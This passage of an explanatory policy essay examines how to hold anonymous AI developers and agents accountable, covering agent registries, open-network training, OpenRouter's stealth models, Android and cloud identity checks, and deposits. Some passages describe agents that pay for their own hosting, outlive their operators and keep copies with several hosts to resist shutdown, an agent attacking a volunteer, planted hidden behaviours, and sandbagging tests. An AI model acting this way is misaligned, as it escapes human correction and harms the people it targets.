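A website can tell from a signed request which company to complain to, and that company knows who its customer is. MJ Rathbun had no such company behind it. People who run agents themselves would have to register them. Chan and colleagues left the practical details for later work but suggested a free automated service like Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates.

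### Why identifiers help even if bad operators don't register

Criminals won't register their agents voluntarily, but if most honest operators do, an agent without an identifier is more likely to be harmful. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website and 20 of them are harmful. If none has an identifier, the site can block the 20 only by blocking the other 980 too. If 90% of the honest agents are registered, the group without identifiers contains 98 honest agents and 20 harmful ones. The site can then block that whole group and lose only a tenth of the honest agents.

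Some websites already treat agents differently depending on whether they can prove who they are. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites with software that identified itself as ChatGPT's page reader but couldn't prove it. About 21% of the sites refused it but served the same software when it claimed to be an ordinary browser. The researchers then used Anthropic's real page reader, which sites could recognise by its internet address. It retrieved 77% of the pages that had refused the researchers' own unverified copy.

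Those results also show the main weakness of identifiers, which is that they work only if a website can tell an unmarked agent from a person. An agent that said it was an AI was turned away, while one that lied about it got in. Puzzles meant to keep out bots are becoming less reliable as AI improves, and stricter checks would make ordinary people prove that they are human.

The approach should work better where people already have to identify themselves. A bank or phone company could require an identifier from every agent because it already checks its customers' identities. On ordinary services, Chan and colleagues would limit how much an agent without an identifier could do but not ban it, partly because a ban might lock out people who run their own agents. Registered users could lend their identifiers to others, so investigators shouldn't rely on a valid identifier alone.

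An identifier might not have prevented the attack on Shambaugh. MJ Rathbun's website already identified it as an agent, and its operator might have registered it willingly. But Shambaugh could have sent a complaint through the registry on the first day, and the operator would have known that a court could obtain their name.

### Models trained by open networks

Even a perfect register works only if there is somebody to list in it, and some projects divide the work among strangers. Developers usually train a large model on chips in one data centre, but an open network uses many people's computers, and those people may know each other only by pseudonyms.

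Each contributor starts with the same weights, trains on different text for a while, and sends back the changes. In its simplest form, the network then averages them:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/R) × Σ Δᵣ

Here wₜ is the set of weights at the start of round t, R is the number of contributors, and Δᵣ is the change that contributor r sends. With 20 contributors, each supplies one-twentieth of the change in a round.

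The largest well-documented example is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model released in March 2026. Earlier projects, such as the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, had used approved contributors, but anyone with suitable hardware could contribute to Covenant-72B by registering a key on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, without giving their name. Software tested whether each contributor's changes improved the model, and contributors earned cryptocurrency for useful work.

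The network trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for Ox Alpha, the training took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, less than a twentieth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Open networks are therefore well behind the leading companies, but they can already train models large enough for EU rules on general-purpose AI to apply.

Covenant-72B still has a known developer, the Covenant AI team, which designed the training run and published the weights. A regulator could ask that team about the data or the tests, even if it never learned who owned the chips. A project whose organisers were also pseudonymous would be a harder case.

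### Agents that pay for their own hosting

An agent with money can also outlast the person who started it. In February 2026, a start-up called Conway Research published Automaton, free software that gives an agent its own cryptocurrency wallet. The agent uses the wallet to pay for its server and the model that runs it, and stops when the money runs out.

An agent doesn't need much money to keep running. One that spends $100 a month on a small server and model use could run for more than four years on $5,000 without earning anything. If its operator died or threw away the password, it might keep going with nobody in charge.

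Such an agent still depends on other people's computers. A host can switch off its server, and a model provider can close its account. Freezing its money is harder if it holds ether, which, unlike USDC, has no issuer to block a wallet. An agent that expects to be shut down could keep copies of itself with several hosts, and investigators would then have to find and shut down all the copies at about the same time.

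Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their models to refuse to deal in cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. This would take fairly little effort, and it would stop many agents from becoming financially independent by accident. It wouldn't stop an operator who gave that instruction at the start, or who used an open-weight model and trained the refusal away. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that if ordinary payment systems restrict agents too tightly, the agents may move to less regulated systems.

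Some governments are considering whether a business run by an agent could be a legal person, as a company is. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a type of company that humans would own and agents would run, and Hadfield and colleagues report a similar proposal in Delaware. An injured person could sue such a company without proving which human had given which instruction. But the company might own almost nothing, and its owners could use it to avoid paying for harm they had caused. The law would protect victims only if it also required the company to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. It also wouldn't cover an agent that nobody had registered.

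### Who has enough control to be responsible

In a project with no single maker, it makes sense to ask who could have changed the result and who could have stopped it.

When an open network trains a model, it usually makes most sense to treat the people who maintain the code as the developer. They choose the training method, write the rules for admitting contributors and often select the data. They can also test the model before anyone publishes it. The case for holding maintainers responsible is weaker for a general tool such as OpenClaw. They choose its default settings and should answer for careless ones, but they don't know what each user will tell an agent to do.

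Token holders vary much more in how much control they have. If ten people hold 60% of the votes in a project, they can jointly change its rules or shut it down. Somebody with a thousandth of a percent can do neither, and may have bought the token as an investment without reading any proposals. The court in the Ooki DAO case treated the members as one group, which lets a regulator reach shared assets without deciding how much blame each member deserves. It would be fairer to base personal liability on who voted for the harmful decision or held the keys needed to carry it out.

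Most contributors of computing power have very little control over the model. In a group of 20 honest contributors, no single one can choose what the finished model will do, and if one leaves, another can take over. But a contributor who sends changes meant to plant a hidden behaviour should answer for that sabotage. The network would need to keep each contributor's changes to prove who did it, and even then it might know the culprit only by a cryptographic key and a wallet.

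Hosts have the most practical power to stop harm, though they usually play the smallest part in causing it, so a duty to act on known problems is appropriate for them here too. A host that knowingly keeps a harmful agent running for the fees has a much weaker excuse than one that doesn't know about the harm.

Chains of agents raise a similar problem. Suppose a travel agent program delegates the flight search to a second agent, the second passes a customer's card details to a third, and the third misuses them. Srinivasan (2026) points out that the business that deployed the first agent may not know which others took part. Courts have rules for dividing blame between several wrongdoers, but a judge can't apply them without a record of what each agent sent to the others. The business chose to let its agent delegate, so it is well placed to keep that record or allow only agents that keep one.

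## Whether developers should have to identify themselves before release

Most searches for an anonymous developer begin after something has gone wrong, when login records may be gone and copies of the model may have spread. Lawmakers or platforms could instead ask developers for a name, a lasting pseudonym or a sum of money before release.

### Five possible rules

The simplest choice is to have no rule. Hugging Face comes close to this, since people can upload models there under a username.

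A platform could instead ask for a stable pseudonym, for example by requiring each developer to sign all their releases with the same key. This gives developers with a long record a reputation to protect. But newcomers have almost no reputation to lose, and an attacker can build a good record in order to abuse it, as the xz Utils attacker did over two years.

Under a deposit rule, the developer leaves money with the host or a neutral firm and gets it back after, say, a year without a violation. The developer could pay in cryptocurrency and stay anonymous. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation, and the developer needs a way to contest that decision without giving a name.

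With confidential identification, one trusted party checks the developer's identity and keeps it from the public. Public identification puts the name on the release.

| Rule | Who checks | What reveals the name | Who is excluded | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nobody | An investigation, a court order or the developer's own choice | Nobody | There is nothing to avoid |
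| Stable pseudonym | The host checks the signature | Nothing, because nobody holds the name | Newcomers, if hosts favour established developers | Start again with a new key, or buy an old one |
| Deposit | The host or a neutral firm checks the payment | Nothing, because the developer loses money instead | People who can't spare the money | Use a host that asks for no deposit |
| Confidential identification | A platform, registry or regulator | A court order, or a violation defined in advance | People without accepted documents, or who don't trust whoever holds the name | Use false papers, a shell company or another host |
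| Public identification | A registry or host, and then anyone | The release itself | People who fear retaliation | Pay someone else to lend their name |

A platform could also let developers choose between paying the deposit and giving their name confidentially. This would still shut out people who can neither afford the deposit nor safely give their name, such as a poor student whose government would punish them for publishing their model.

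### OpenRouter's stealth programme

OpenRouter already runs something close to confidential identification, dealing directly with the developer while users see only a code name. In April 2025, OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model for a public trial, according to Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). Engineers had a day to deal with error messages and message formats that would have revealed OpenAI as the developer. The code-named models Pony Alpha and Hunter Alpha followed in February and March 2026. Pony Alpha was Z.ai's GLM-5, according to Riley's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026).

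OpenRouter's main terms have required users of stealth models to accept a separate agreement since July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). The 14 September version of that agreement, OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), covers what the platform may hide and what happens to users' prompts.

OpenRouter promises that its contracts will forbid anonymous providers from trying to identify users, so it must have someone to sign with. But the agreement contains nothing about how OpenRouter checks who that is, and a shell company might pass. Nor does it set out when OpenRouter would reveal the name to an injured person. OpenRouter has offices in New York, so a US court could order it to hand over whatever records it has.

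OpenRouter can withhold a provider's "name or origin" if the provider asks, and the origin can matter as much as the name. Riley notes that in January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, as Z.ai was then known, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. An engineer who pasted controlled technical data into Ox Alpha could therefore have broken export law without knowing it. OpenRouter could reduce this risk by publishing each provider's country and whether the provider is on such a list. Providers might object, because those two facts would have made Z.ai much easier to identify.

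Users get free access in return for their content, which OpenRouter can share with the provider. If OpenRouter announces in a model's listing that the provider will train on prompts, the provider keeps them in full. OpenRouter promised in its listing for Ox Alpha that the provider would keep prompts but not train on them, though Riley found that broader terms for anonymous previews allowed training. Under the September agreement, the listing determines whether the provider can train on prompts.

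OpenRouter gives the provider a hashed ID in place of each user's identity. This doesn't hide names, passwords or company code that users type into their prompts. Users also have to promise that they have permission to share everything they submit, which is hard to do when they don't know who will receive it.

Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), a user can recover no more from the company than they paid it in the previous 12 months, or $100 if that is greater. Stealth models are free, so someone who used nothing else could recover at most $100. Users also agree to cover OpenRouter's costs if their use of the service leads someone else to make a claim. A non-user harmed by a stealth model hasn't accepted these terms and could sue OpenRouter, but would have to show why OpenRouter was at fault for another company's model.

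The terms also restrict safety testing. Users need written approval before they try to break a model's safeguards, and OpenRouter often decides within five business days. Ox Alpha appeared on a Thursday, and Z.ai claimed it the following Wednesday. A tester who applied under this rule on the first day might have received permission a day after Z.ai claimed the model. The stealth agreement also bans reverse engineering and publishing confidential details of a model's performance. OpenRouter could interpret those bans to cover some of outsiders' work on Ox Alpha.

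This is the programme's worst feature, because independent tests matter most when nobody can question the developer. OpenRouter could fix it by approving safety tests of stealth models in advance.

Knowing a provider's name also doesn't ensure that it behaves well. In November 2026, outside researchers reported that some companies on OpenRouter had lost data or broken their own data policies. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the platform dropped three providers the same week and removed 125 model connections from its list of those that keep no data, some only as a precaution. Nothing suggests that the three were stealth providers, and OpenRouter had business relationships with all of them, yet it learned of the problem from outsiders.

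The programme has worked mainly because companies like OpenAI and Z.ai wanted to claim their models eventually. It sets no fixed deadline for this, and Cypher Alpha was still unclaimed after half a year. A law could build on the programme by setting a standard for the identity check, a deadline for naming the developer, and clear grounds for revealing the name sooner.

### Google's checks on Android developers

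Google's verification of Android developers is a much larger experiment in identifying people before others can install their software. Google intends it to stop malicious developers from "hiding behind anonymity" (Android Developers Blog, 2026). Developers must give Google their legal name, address, email and phone number, and possibly a government ID, according to Digital Watch's *Google to require developer identity checks for sideloaded Android apps*.

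Enforcement of Android developer verification began on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, with seven app stores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google will extend it worldwide from January 2027, first to apps from those stores and then, over several months, to apps from every other source.

Certified Android phones block the normal installation of apps from unregistered developers. These phones make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to a count by the open-source app catalogue F-Droid, cited in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

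There are two main exceptions. Students and hobbyists can open an account without paying a fee or showing a government ID, and share their apps with up to 50 devices. Experienced users can also install unregistered apps through a process with extra steps.

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, objects that developers will have to pay Google, accept its terms, prove that they hold their signing key, and list every app they have made or plan to make. It also argues that people will need Google's approval to write an app and give it to friends. That second claim overstates the rule as it now works, because of the hobbyist accounts and the special process. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) describes that process as deliberately inconvenient but still available.

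The campaign's objection to Google's control is stronger. Google wrote the exceptions and can change them, as it did when it raised the hobbyist limit from 20 devices to 50. A volunteer whose free app has 5,000 users can't rely on the hobbyist account and may have to choose between giving Google a legal name and losing most of those users.

Google reports that registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, so most users will notice little change. But a few popular apps make up a large share of installs, so the remaining 1% could include many small apps. It is too early to know whether the programme reduces malware. Criminals could register with stolen documents or buy an account from someone who has passed the check.

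Google's approach would be hard to copy for AI models. Google can enforce its rule because its software on phones checks each app during installation. No company has similar control over all the computers that run models. A chipmaker or operating system developer could block unregistered weights, but people could install software without that check on their own machines.

The hobbyist exception doesn't transfer well to AI either. Capping an app at 50 phones limits the harm it can do, because each copy mostly affects the person who installed it. But one copy of a nudify model on a server can make images for millions of visitors. A similar exception for AI would have to depend on how capable the model is or how many people its operator serves.

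### Checks on cloud customers

Governments could also identify developers when they rent computers for training. Some cloud computing rules require companies to identify their customers, while others mainly restrict who may buy.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, keep details such as their addresses and means of payment, and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the proposal.

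A narrower rule followed in January 2026 for certain chips sold to China. The firm receiving the chips must have "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised people from using them remotely, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exporter must describe those procedures to the US regulator. It must also list the intended remote users in China and several other countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Officials therefore get some names, but only of people who use those chips.

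The rule in force since 19 November 2026 mainly restricts buyers. The United States had treated renting computing power over the internet as outside its export controls since 2009, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't buy. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

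The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold.

This rule requires data centres to investigate their customers and who owns them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify the end users. But the check is meant to establish where a customer or its parent company is based, and it doesn't create a record of who trained which model. An American or Dutch developer planning an anonymous release would not need a licence.

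Even a rule that identified every cloud customer would have limits. Fine-tuning Ox Alpha enough to remove its refusals might take about 10¹⁸ calculations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that many in about 45 minutes, though the model would need several chips to hold it. The cloud company would know the customer's name, but the job would look like thousands of others it ran that day.

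Cloud companies don't usually know what their customers are training, so investigators with a model of unknown origin would have no obvious customer account to ask about. A cloud company could store a hash of each finished model that leaves its servers, but the hash would link a copy to a customer only if the copy had not been altered.

Identity checks on cloud customers are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a suspect. If investigators already suspect someone, rental records can show whether that person had enough computing power at the right time.

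### Comparing a penalty with a deposit

A deposit can deter violations better than a much larger fine, because nobody has to find the developer to collect it. Suppose the law sets a $1 million penalty for a violation. Investigators have a 10% chance of identifying an anonymous developer and, if they do, a 30% chance of making that person pay. The expected cost of a violation is:

$1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.30 = $30,000

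Now suppose a host takes a $50,000 deposit and keeps it in 80% of violations:

$50,000 × 0.80 = $40,000

These figures are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. The penalty becomes the stronger deterrent if the chance of identification rises above 13.3%, if the chance of enforcement rises above 40%, or if the host keeps the deposit in fewer than 60% of violations.

| Assumptions | Expected cost of the penalty | Expected cost of the deposit |
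|---|---|---|
| As above | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Investigators identify 20% of developers | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| The host keeps the deposit in half of violations | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Release by file sharing, with a 0.1% chance of identification | $300 | $0 |

The host also has to distinguish guilty developers from innocent ones. If it wrongly kept the deposits of 10% of developers who followed the rules, obeying the rules would cost a developer $5,000 on average. A developer would then gain only $35,000 by obeying. A neutral firm should hold the money, because a host that could keep it would have a reason to find violations.

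Neither measure would deter a service that expected to make $100,000 by breaking the rules. The deposit would also cost honest developers $2,500 a year, assuming $50,000 tied up at 5% interest. Requiring one for each of the roughly 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in mid-2025 would have tied up about $10 billion. A deposit of this size is realistic only for a few unusually capable models.

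File sharing, the last row of the table, is the hardest case. With software such as BitTorrent, users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no host can demand a deposit or refuse the upload. The penalty still applies, but a careful person who uploads a file once and never mentions it again has little reason to fear it. File sharing isn't suspicious in itself, since Mistral has released models this way under its own name.

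### The case for anonymous publication

People who defend anonymous releases see a model as something a person publishes, like a pamphlet or a piece of research. On this view, the state should punish crimes but shouldn't demand a developer's name before anyone has done harm.

In the United States, opponents of an identification requirement can point to *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required a name on campaign literature. The Supreme Court struck the law down and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". It noted that Ohio could still punish fraud and libel directly.

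A confidential register would be less intrusive than Ohio's law, because the name wouldn't appear on the release. But in *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court also struck down a village's rule requiring people to get a permit with their name on it before going door to door to promote a cause. Someone who objects to registering before publishing a model could argue that a registration requirement is like the village's permit rule.

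The argument also depends on whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a US rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program online. A panel of appeals judges ruled in his favour in 1999 and treated source code as speech. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

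Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is, because programmers can read code to learn how it works, while a list of billions of numbers means little to a reader. Still, researchers study weights, and publishing them is often the only way for others to check a claim about a model.

Developers have practical reasons to stay anonymous that don't depend on American law. A programmer in China who publishes a version of Qwen without its political censorship could go to prison. An employee who releases a tool that exposes faults in their company's model could lose their job. Even routine volunteer work can attract attacks, as Scott Shambaugh found.

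A confidential register protects these people only while the names stay secret. From 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, although users could still appear under a nickname. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from the company behind two of the country's most popular sites. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the law the following year and found no good evidence that it had reduced illegal posts. Even if a register is secure against theft, a government can demand the names in it.

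Finally, a small burden can be enough to stop a volunteer. Someone who spends a weekend adapting a model to a rare language earns nothing from it. If they have to send a passport to a foreign company first, they may not bother, and the loss will go unnoticed.

### Requiring a name only above a threshold

These are good reasons not to demand a name for every model, but they are weaker for the most capable ones. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training is not in Margaret McIntyre's position, and a confidential identity check would hardly burden it. Such a model could also do much more harm than a leaflet. If it could help someone make a biological weapon, officials would urgently need to know what its developer had tested and who else had a copy, and waiting for a lawsuit would take too long.

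Lawmakers could require developers to identify themselves confidentially only if their models exceed some threshold, but it would be hard to tell whether an unknown model does. EU and Californian law set thresholds by the number of calculations used in training, which only the developer knows for certain.

If the weights are public, outsiders can sometimes estimate that number by counting the parameters and guessing how much text the developer used. By the rule of thumb introduced earlier, a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would have taken 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train on 10 trillion tokens, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ on 40 trillion. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between the two. The estimate is more useful for Ox Alpha, which is small enough that it would have needed about 93 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. While Ox Alpha was only a hosted service, outsiders couldn't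 count its parameters either.

A threshold based on abilities would be closer to what matters, and would also cover someone who cheaply makes an existing model more dangerous. But test results are uncertain. If the law had required a name from the developer of any model that solved 60% of DeepSWE's coding tasks, Ox Alpha's score of 63% would not have settled whether the rule applied, because 60% was well within the margin of error. A tester would need about 1,000 tasks, roughly nine times as many as DeepSWE has, to narrow that margin to three points either side. A developer could also avoid the rule by training the model to do badly on the test.

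In doubtful cases, hosts could put the burden on the uploader. A host can read a model's size from its files in seconds and compare its weights with those of known models. It could publish small models and harmless variations on familiar ones without asking for a name. For a large model of unknown origin, it could ask the uploader either to identify themselves confidentially or to wait while independent testers examined the model. Testing would delay some harmless releases, but their developers could remain anonymous.

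When developers must identify themselves should depend on how they offer the model. If a hosted model turns out to be above the threshold, the platform can still demand the developer's name and suspend the service until it gets one. For downloadable weights, the identity check needs to happen before the first download, because identifying the developer afterwards won't recover the copies people have already downloaded.
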